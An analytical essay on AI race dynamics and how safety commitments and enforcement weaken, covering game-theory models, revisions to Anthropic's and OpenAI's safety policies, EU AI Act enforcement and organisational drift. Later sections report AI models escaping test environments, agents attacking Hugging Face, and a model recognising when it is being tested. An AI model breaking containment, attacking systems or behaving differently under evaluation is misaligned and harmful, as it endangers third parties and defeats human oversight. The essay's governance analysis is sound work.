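The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill matters more than cutting safety. At *µ* = 2, abandoning safety completely gains a team one point, which is half the skill gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

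Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If one team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. It also causes a disaster slightly more often in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The risk of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

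Adding teams raises the risk because each team wins less often. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so its own carelessness seldom harms it, but extra speed helps it as much as it would with two. The table applies the formulas to *µ* = 2 as an example.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
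| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, because the cut only matters if it wins. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the second team must cut its safety to *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of a successful AI. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is the better choice unless the leader has already reduced its safety to Δ/*e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader must therefore cut its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, which means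 a 70% chance of disaster.

Both results have exceptions. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins a crowded race. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five. Public information can also be safer than private information when both enmity and the importance of skill are low. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1, the risk is 42% if all capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own. Keeping every team ignorant of all capabilities, including its own, is never riskier than either, but it is hardly practical.

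Governments have more influence over enmity. In the table, halving enmity cuts the risk for five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams into joint projects.

In this model, rivals who know more about each other's capability are usually less careful, which complicates international agreements that rely on inspections. Inspectors mainly need to know whether a country is obeying the limits, but it may be hard to learn that without also learning about its capability. If an agreement collapsed after years of inspections, the former members might know exactly how close the race was.

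The model is much simpler than a real race. It has one race with one winner, the teams can't make agreements, and they all know how risky their choices are. In a real race, people disagree about the danger, and their disagreement can determine whether restraint is possible.

### When holding back is the best reply

Carlsmith thinks that describing the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, as people often do, makes the problem look harder than it may be. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. But if building superintelligence is dangerous enough, a country that expects its rival to hold back should want to hold back too, even without a treaty.

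In his example, there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if the rival does. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%. To compare these outcomes, suppose, for illustration, that your country values a world it leads at 1, a world the rival leads at 0.5, a shared world at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If both rush, each country is equally likely to be first.

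| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| **You rush** | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Each country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or rushes. Both holding back and both rushing are stable outcomes, because neither country gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate but can each catch a hare alone. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice for a country that is at least 46% sure its rival will hold back too.

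The outcome of a stag hunt can depend on what each side expects the other to do. If officials on each side assume the other will defect, both sides will rush, and each will take the other's rushing as proof that it was right. Carlsmith therefore thinks countries should signal their willingness to cooperate while cooperation is still possible.

The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will hold back. If it has four rivals that decide independently, and a rush by any one of them is enough to make restraint fail, it has to be about 82% sure that each will hold back to be 46% sure that all four will. With ten rivals, it has to be about 93% sure of each for the same overall confidence.

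Cooperation can also be easier than in a stag hunt. Carlsmith points out that a second country's rush may add danger, because one country's safety methods can fail where the other's work. If both countries build superintelligence and their failures are independent, the chance that both systems are safe is only 50% × 40%, or 20%, and a rush by both is worth about 0.15. Being left behind is worth 0.2, so each country should hold back regardless of what the other does.

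### A belief that has to be shared

All of this depends on the countries believing in the danger. Suppose both think that rushing carries a 10% risk of extinction, whoever wins, and that mutual restraint carries 5%. Rushing alone is then worth 0.9 to a country and mutual restraint 0.71, so each will rush even if it is sure the other will hold back. If both rush, each gets 0.675, slightly less than under mutual restraint. The stag hunt has become a true prisoner's dilemma. If the risk from rushing is really 50% when one country wins and 60% when the other does, the two countries will have underestimated the danger and accepted a 55% chance of extinction.

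With these values, even perfectly safe restraint is the best reply only if the perceived risk of rushing alone is above 25%. Many people who take the danger seriously would put the risk lower. If a shared world were worth 0.9 instead of 0.75, the threshold would fall to 10%. An agreement that divides the benefits of AI generously might therefore last longer than one that relies on fear.

A single sceptical country can undo restraint. A government that sees no danger and thinks it has a better-than-even chance of winning prefers a race to any agreement. Carlsmith stresses that such an actor would rush regardless and would not want a regime that slowed everyone down. A rival that still believes in the danger is then in the right-hand column of the table, where its best response is to rush too.

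A successful regime may weaken the belief that it is needed. If a compute cap or pause works, dangerous systems don't appear and catastrophes don't happen. After ten quiet years, a new government could easily conclude that the threat was exaggerated and that its predecessors gave up growth for nothing. People would expect to see no disasters whether the regime was working or had never been necessary.

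Belief in the danger should sometimes fade. If researchers find an alignment method that carries over to more capable systems, the danger is lower and the controls should loosen. But people may loosen them without evidence of such a method. A regime would need a way to keep showing that the danger still exists, for example by regularly testing contained systems for dangerous behaviour, and rivals would have to trust the results.

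Penalties can partly make up for a weaker belief in the danger. Suppose inspectors who catch a country rushing can stop it and leave it behind its rival, an outcome worth 0.45 to the country under the more optimistic beliefs. The country would then comply if it expected to be caught at least 42% of the time. But governments that no longer see much danger also have less reason to pay for inspectors or punish violations, so the penalties may weaken along with the belief.

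Rivals must also trust each other's future governments. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two difficulties. After a "power shift", the country could gain far more by breaking its promise than it would lose from any penalty agreed before it became so powerful. A "type shift" happens when new leaders take office or existing leaders change their aims, so even an honest promise doesn't show what the country's leaders will want later.

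Leaders normally keep public promises partly because breaking them is embarrassing. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from doing so. When a country cheats, foreign governments normally punish it by refusing to deal with it in future, but this matters less if the country no longer needs them.

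They are more hopeful about realistic cases. Adversaries don't know whether AI can give one country such an advantage, whether the United States will get it, or whether it would want to abuse it. Given this doubt, a modest reassurance may be enough to prevent a war, and it may need to last only until the adversaries catch up. In the two-country game, reassurance would raise the value of a world the rival leads. If that value rose from 0.5 to 0.7 and nothing else changed, a country would need to be only 39% sure of its rival's restraint, down from 46%.

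### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies have put their commitments in writing, so we can see what competition did to them. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that matched safeguards to its models' abilities through "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. According to PC Gamer, the original text said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready before the next level.

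Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still included an explicit promise. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic couldn't provide it, the company would not train another model of equal or greater ability. If a model in training turned out to be that capable, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

In a footnote, however, Anthropic said that if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act.

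Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, made this kind of condition central. In it, Anthropic separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out when the company would still delay, but these promises cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

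| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Pause training until they are | No general promise to pause |
| Anthropic has a clear lead | As above | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | As above | Delay until its own are at least as good |
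| A close rival has weak safeguards | May lower its own, after saying so | No promise to delay |

The two remaining promises fit the theory closely. In the race model, a leader can put more into safety the further ahead it is, and Anthropic promises to delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". Anthropic also promises to match careful rivals, which is what a player in a stag hunt would offer. But it makes no promise for a close race against a careless rival, where some of the worst risks in the model arise. It also acknowledges that it will often not have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

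Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge but nobody could show that they were dangerous, and longer laboratory studies finished only after stronger models had appeared. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

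In the policy itself, Anthropic also argued more broadly that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Critics saw the change as a broken promise. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make some effort but do nothing that would interfere much with its business. The change also weakens the case for anyone else to promise more: "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

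The footnote weakens the charge of betrayal, since Anthropic had never promised to keep its safeguards whatever its rivals did. But the policy has still changed a lot, even though the underlying argument is the same. Under the old policy, a pause was the rule and competition a possible exception, whereas Anthropic now has to delay only if conditions among its competitors are favourable.

Anthropic's argument also depends on its being safer than the companies that would overtake it. In the race model, all teams are alike. When nobody knows any team's capability, the risk in that model falls from 60% to 50% if one of five teams leaves, because the others face less competition. Leaving the race increases the danger only if the team that leaves is more careful than the rest, or does safety research that the others use. Anthropic can make a reasonable case that it meets both conditions, but every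 developer is tempted to believe the same about itself.

Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause after 889 days, before it became very expensive to keep. The company had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 at what it considered reasonable cost, but had left the higher levels largely undefined. Two weeks before withdrawing the promise, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to be confident that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell below the next threshold for automating AI research. Governments have also tended to abandon AI rules just before companies had to comply.

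Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, strengthening it in some ways and weakening it in others. In April it gave the power to approve external reviewers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company. In July it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see the complete risk reports, and instead required that at least 200 employees see them. The July version still includes the appendix on competitors.

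### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI had made its rules depend partly on what competitors did ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. In April 2025 it announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

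The argument for the clause resembles Anthropic's. A strict safeguard prevents little harm if people can get the same dangerous help from a competitor's model, and it may drive them there. Critics still singled out the clause, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

The conditions matter because they would make a quiet retreat a breach of policy, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. The third condition is also weaker than it sounds, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, any single company can argue that its own adjustment adds little risk. If several companies reason this way, each step may look harmless while the total risk rises. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response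 to the others.

Such clauses also let the least careful developer trigger exceptions to other companies' rules, even if it never promised anything itself. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals could instead tighten rules, but it applies only if all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards, while OpenAI's clause applies if just one lacks them.

By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and Astra had come close to the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of compute. If that overhead applied to all of a developer's computing, and methods improved threefold a year, the developer would fall about two months behind a rival without it. That is a modest delay to accept for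 safety, but a noticeable one in a race where leads are short.

### Restraint in 2026

Competitive pressure did not always lead companies to abandon safety in 2026. In April, Anthropic held back its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (Bau, 2026) recounts that the model had broken out of its test environment and reached the open internet. Anthropic gave early access to organisations that defend computer systems, so that they could prepare before other developers' models became as good at hacking.

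Bau contrasts Anthropic's decision with OpenAI's in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, which he regards as theatre because OpenAI had nothing at stake. Anthropic was giving up revenue amid fierce competition. He praises Anthropic's decision but adds "at least so far", since he expects investors and the national security establishment to push for a quick end to such restraint. Version 3.0 would also predict this kind of restraint, because a company with a lead risks less by waiting and Anthropic could keep using the model itself.

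In the same month, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. It later paused some of its work twice that year, and so did OpenAI. Anthropic therefore paused more visibly after dropping its general promise than it had while the promise was in force. A written commitment is evidently not necessary for restraint. But without one, a company may choose not to pause, and its rivals can't plan around a decision it hasn't promised to make.

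Amodei's public position moved further than his company's policy. In September 2026, in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. If the race were a pure prisoner's dilemma, there would be little reason to expect one rival to match another's concession.

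The pledge was also the least demanding of the three steps. An on-site evaluator needn't slow a developer down, whereas coordination on pace would, and the two companies agreed on the principle of coordinating pace without agreeing on a limit. Access alone also doesn't ensure that repairs are verified. The outside evaluators who found weaknesses at OpenAI had still not verified its repairs by late October. The pledges will be harder to keep when an evaluator objects to a model that a company is about to release and a competitor has a similar one ready.

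Most of this restraint followed incidents in which models broke out of tests or attacked real organisations, which supports the idea that it depends on perceived danger. Those incidents made the risk more vivid to several competitors at once, and the two-country game favours holding back under that condition. If better safeguards prevent further incidents, the companies may feel safer and the pressure to release may return, even if the larger danger has not fallen.

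Anthropic doesn't present voluntary promises as the long-term answer. It wrote in version 3.0 that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments, and Amodei has since asked for laws to slow development. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic even about regulation within one country, but he has more hope for it than for international restraint, because solving coordination problems among private companies is a normal job for a state. A law that binds every American developer would remove the fear of losing to another American company but not the fear of losing to a Chinese one, which lobbyists can use against the law.

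## How does enforcement weaken while the rule stays in force?

A law that binds every developer can still fail if nobody applies it. Enforcement decay occurs when officials apply a control less and less while its text stays the same. Unlike repeal, it can happen without a vote, and often nobody intends it.

### When breaking the rule pays

A company that cares only about money obeys a rule when

*p* × *F* > *G*

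where *p* is the probability that an authority detects and punishes a breach, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is what the company gains from the breach. The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, gave this old idea its modern form. One well-known consequence is that a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing each of them more. If it halves *p* and doubles *F*, the expected penalty stays the same.

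A regulator can make up for a lower chance of detection by raising the fine, but only up to the legal maximum. Suppose a breach is worth €100 million and the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. The rule deters as long as the chance of being caught and fined is above 6.7%. If the regulator catches one violator in ten, the expected fine is €150 million, which is more than the gain. If budget cuts reduce that to one in twenty, the expected fine falls to €75 million and breaking the rule becomes profitable. Breaking the rule also becomes profitable if the budget holds but the gain doubles to €200 million.

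The next table starts with a stronger deterrent. The regulator catches one violator in five, so the expected fine is €300 million, three times what a violator gains.

| What changes each year | Time until the rule stops deterring |
|---|---|
| The chance of detection falls by 5% of its level | 21 years |
| The gain grows by 20% | 6.0 years |
| Both | 4.7 years |

An agency could therefore keep its whole budget and still lose its ability to enforce the rule within about six years, just because the gain from breaking it had grown. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, already sees something like this. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports her warning that companies under competitive pressure may release products they haven't tested enough.

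The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets out the fines under the EU's AI Act for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, or about eleven days of sales. If a breach is worth €3 billion to that company, the fine can't deter it even if detection is certain.

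A cap set as a percentage of turnover rises as the company grows, unlike a fixed sum. But it keeps up with the gain from breaking the rule only if that gain grows no faster than turnover, and it lags by a year because it is based on the previous year's turnover. If a company triples its sales in a year, 3% of the previous year's turnover is 1% of the current year's. Most fines would fall below the maximum, since the Commission has to keep them proportionate. It can impose a fine only for intentional or negligent conduct, and the EU's Court of Justice can then reduce or cancel it.

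Few companies are as calculating as the formula assumes. Many people obey laws out of habit or conviction, and a company may fear lawsuits and lost customers more than the fine, so compliance holds up better than the formula predicts. But companies act on their own estimate of *p*, and they have little reason to think it is high if the regulator has never punished anyone.

Fines work especially badly for catastrophic risks. In the standard theory, the ideal fine equals the harm divided by the chance of detection, so a harm of €1 trillion with a 25% chance of detection would call for a fine of €4 trillion. No company could pay that, and the authority would be imposing it after the catastrophe.

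### Shutting a model out of the market

The European Commission's *Article 93* page describes a stronger power under the AI Act: the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Suppose the company with €50 billion in turnover makes a fifth of its sales in the EU and keeps two-fifths of that as profit. A year's exclusion would cost it €4 billion, which deters a breach worth €3 billion if *p* is above 75%. If the exclusion lasts two years, a *p* above 37.5% is enough. The fine has a ceiling, whereas the cost of exclusion keeps rising until the company complies. Exclusion also takes the dangerous model off the market, which a fine alone does not do.

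If a provider ignores a request to withdraw its model, however, the penalty under Article 101 is again only a fine of up to 3%. A company could in principle pay the fine and keep selling the model, though its European customers might not want to buy from a supplier that openly defies the law. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and it has provisionally found a breach. Neither power does much about a model that a company uses only internally.

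A severe penalty can also lower *p*, which includes the chance that officials are willing to impose it. Withdrawing a widely used model would hurt the European businesses that rely on it. As those businesses become more dependent on the model, the company that provides it has less reason to fear that officials will order its withdrawal.

### Four months of European enforcement

The EU postponed other duties but not the Commission's AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2026. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information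 requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

According to Mondaq, one set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

In July, officials said Anthropic and OpenAI had told the Commission about their models' break-ins before announcing them (Foo, 2026). Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter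 #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Replies to the European Commission's requests for information arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had not fined anyone, and a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

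The AI Act may not cover the incidents. It exempts research activities, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption includes testing. Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggest that the break-ins could instead be treated as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the dispute as a test of whether the law applies to models that escape from a testing environment. If the lawyers are right, a company could cause serious harm without breaching the rules, and adding inspectors would not change that.

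The Commission also has few staff for enforcement. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*). An open letter that Uuk summarises points out that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them.

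Four months is too short to show whether enforcement has weakened, but the pressures that could weaken it are already visible. Bloomberg notes that formal probes could worsen relations with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. To avoid a trade dispute, the Commission could open fewer cases without changing the AI Act.

### How careful organisations drift

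So far, a breach has been something that a company chooses. In many disasters, nobody decided to break a rule.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped past the rubber rings that should have sealed a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had first found damage to a ring in 1981. The design allowed for no damage, so they studied the problem, decided that the safety margin was large enough, and kept flying. Damage of that kind then counted as normal, and they judged worse damage against the new standard. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She had expected to find managers who broke the rules to keep to the schedule, but found people who mostly followed them. A fine would have had little effect on these people, because they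 didn't think they were doing anything wrong.

In 1997 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described the pressures that produce such shifts. He pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving inside three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes bankrupt; beyond the second, staff have more work than they can manage; and beyond the third, accidents happen. Managers push away from bankruptcy and workers push away from overload, so both push towards accidents. Cost savings show up in every budget, but nobody can see exactly where the accident boundary lies. Extra layers of protection can increase the danger, because when one layer fails the others still prevent an accident and nobody notices the failure.

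*The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, looks for such problems in an organisation with every reason to be careful, the American military in its handling of nuclear weapons. The military had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, but its records contained a long series of close calls. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon. Sagan found that backup systems sometimes caused new confusion, and that units had good reasons to hide or explain away their mistakes, so the lessons didn't spread. He thought the military's clean record was partly luck. An AI regulator's ten years without a disaster could be partly luck too.

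### When the company inspects itself

Enforcement also weakens through regulatory capture, when an agency gradually comes to serve the industry it oversees. This usually happens without bribery, because officials depend on the companies for information, spend their working days with company engineers, and may hope to work for the companies later. An agency with too few experts may even let company staff do some of the inspecting.

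The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new aircraft, handed more of its work on Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing employees while the certification requirement stayed the same. Under a system Boeing had used since 2009, some of its employees checked designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them. Early in the MAX project, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to these employees. By November 2016, they were responsible for 79 of 91, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

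The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed the plane climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and the FAA accepted Boeing's request to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who represented the FAA said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

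One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS in both crashes. After the first, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

The aftermath supports using the loss of market access as a penalty. Boeing paid a criminal fine of $243.6 million, but in January 2020 it estimated that the grounding would cost more than $18 billion in total, over 70 times as much. Yet the prospect of such a loss hadn't made Boeing careful enough, presumably because the people saving time and money on the project didn't expect a crash. This is again the problem Rasmussen described, and a larger penalty doesn't solve it.

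Delegation can be reasonable. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone, and the FAA could never have hired enough people to repeat all their work. In 2019 the FAA took back responsibility for issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again. That may well have been justified, but it suggests that workload steadily pushes an agency back towards delegation. The pressure would be stronger in AI, where most of the experts already work for the developers. The White House accord of September 2026 delegates from the start, since each company hires its own auditor.

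### Can enforcement recover?

Enforcement can recover from these pressures, as it did under the Montreal Protocol. The treaty's members had banned production of CFC-11 worldwide from 2010, and governments reported making almost none. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues showed from air samples that emissions had instead risen by about a quarter since 2012. Researchers later used measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace at least two-fifths of the increase to eastern China, mainly to two provinces. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese factories that admitted using the gas to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their level before the increase.

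The violation did not appear in the official reports. Scientists found it by measuring the air themselves, and no company or government could stop CFC-11 from mixing into it. Even so, the illegal production went on for about five years before anyone exposed it. The ozone layer could withstand that delay, but an AI regime would need much faster detection, and AI training releases nothing as easy to trace as a gas with no natural source.

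Some organisations resist drift for decades. From the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley studied what they called high-reliability organisations, including US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. These had remarkably few accidents for such dangerous work. Their staff trained constantly, and in an emergency the person who knew most about the problem took charge, whatever their rank. The organisations also rewarded people for admitting mistakes. In a story that this research made famous, a sailor on the carrier USS Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where it could have wrecked an engine. Commanders diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and honoured the sailor at a ceremony the next day.

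The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, but a good record can hide many near misses, so Sagan's close calls are a good reason not to take such findings at face value. Unlike AI developers, the organisations also had generous budgets and technology that changed slowly enough for people to learn it thoroughly. A carrier crew lands planes many times a day and sees at once when something goes wrong, whereas an AI company changes its systems every few months and may never have seen the failure it most needs to prevent.

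Drift therefore seems to be a constant pressure that organisations can resist with continued effort. That effort fits the definition of upkeep, but it is harder than inspecting the same site each spring, because the inspectors have to keep looking for trouble after years of finding none.

### A simulation connected to the internet

According to KultureGeek, the configuration error behind Anthropic's three AI break-ins in 2026 occurred at Irregular, an outside company that ran the tests, and the models' methods were fairly simple. Anthropic's description of this as an operational failure seems fair as far as it goes. Checking whether a test machine can reach the internet is very routine safety work that needs no new invention, and somebody failed to keep it up.

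Rasmussen's missing layer could arise in such an arrangement. The developer relies on its contractor to isolate the test, the contractor relies on its standard setup, and the model's instructions describe everything it sees as simulated. Each looks like a protection, but none checks the others. It is less clear whether Vaughan's account also applies, because the public record doesn't show whether anyone had seen signs of trouble before July and got used to them.

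OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was a different kind of failure, because its agents used a previously unknown flaw in the company's internal software that a routine check might not have found. But OpenAI's September incident began with another configuration error, even though the company had already tightened its controls. Sagan would not have been surprised that the lesson from one accident failed to prevent the next. Borak reported that Meta's models were also involved in the incidents that preceded the EU's first requests, so the carelessness was not limited to one company.

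An ordinary spot check would probably miss failures this rare. Only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed had reached real systems. An inspector who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, and would have had to read about 45,000 for a 90% chance. An automatic alarm on the network connection could have caught the first one as it happened.

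### What slows the decay

Measurement works best when it doesn't depend on the company under inspection. The CFC-11 case is evidence for this, and so is an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat with factories that had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Both groups had auditors from the same profession and faced the same legal limits. If AI auditing follows the White House accord, it will start out like the group whose factories hired their own auditors. Under the EU's rules for model evaluations, by contrast, the European Commission appoints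 the outside experts and considers whether they have had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous twelve months.

Unannounced inspections reveal what a company does on an ordinary day. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official laboratory tests for years because their software recognised the tests and cut emissions while they lasted. Researchers discovered the difference by driving the cars on normal roads. An AI model may also recognise a test, as OpenAI's Astra sometimes did, so inspectors have to conceal the test from the model as well as the company. The European Commission can demand the same access to a model that the provider's employees have, including access to its weights, and can make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

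Random visits alone are not enough, though. In a second Gujarat experiment, Duflo and her colleagues doubled inspections at some factories and assigned the extra ones at random. Compliance barely improved, because officials had a good idea of which factories were the worst and random visits mostly went elsewhere. The researchers estimated that inspections reduced pollution three times as much when officials chose the targets. A sensible AI inspectorate would base most of its visits on suspicion and choose the rest at random, so that no company could be sure of avoiding inspection.

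Suspicion often starts with an employee. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17% of them, against 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator. In health care, where American law gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%. Of the employees who were publicly named, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. The AI Office has set up a whistleblower tool, as Mätzler mentions, but it is of limited use to an engineer who expects that using it will end their career. Legal protection and perhaps a reward would raise *p* more than the tool alone.

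Rotating inspectors makes capture less likely, because nobody spends long enough at one company to adopt its view of what is normal. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. Some of those factories may have improved, but familiarity probably explains part of the difference. But a newcomer needs time to understand a complicated system, and the AI Office's safety unit, with some 40 people, has too few to keep replacing its specialists. The office could move them regularly between companies and pair each newcomer with someone who already knows the site.

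## Do lasting controls need a stream of technical work themselves?

Institutions already know how to rotate inspectors, check readings and protect whistleblowers, so these tasks are upkeep. The case for relying on governance controls rests on the assumption that most of their work is of this kind. In a regime that limits both computing power and research, only some of the work is upkeep.

| Task | Upkeep or invention? | What could change the answer |
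|---|---|---|
| Tracking newly made chips | Upkeep | Small factories that can make AI chips |
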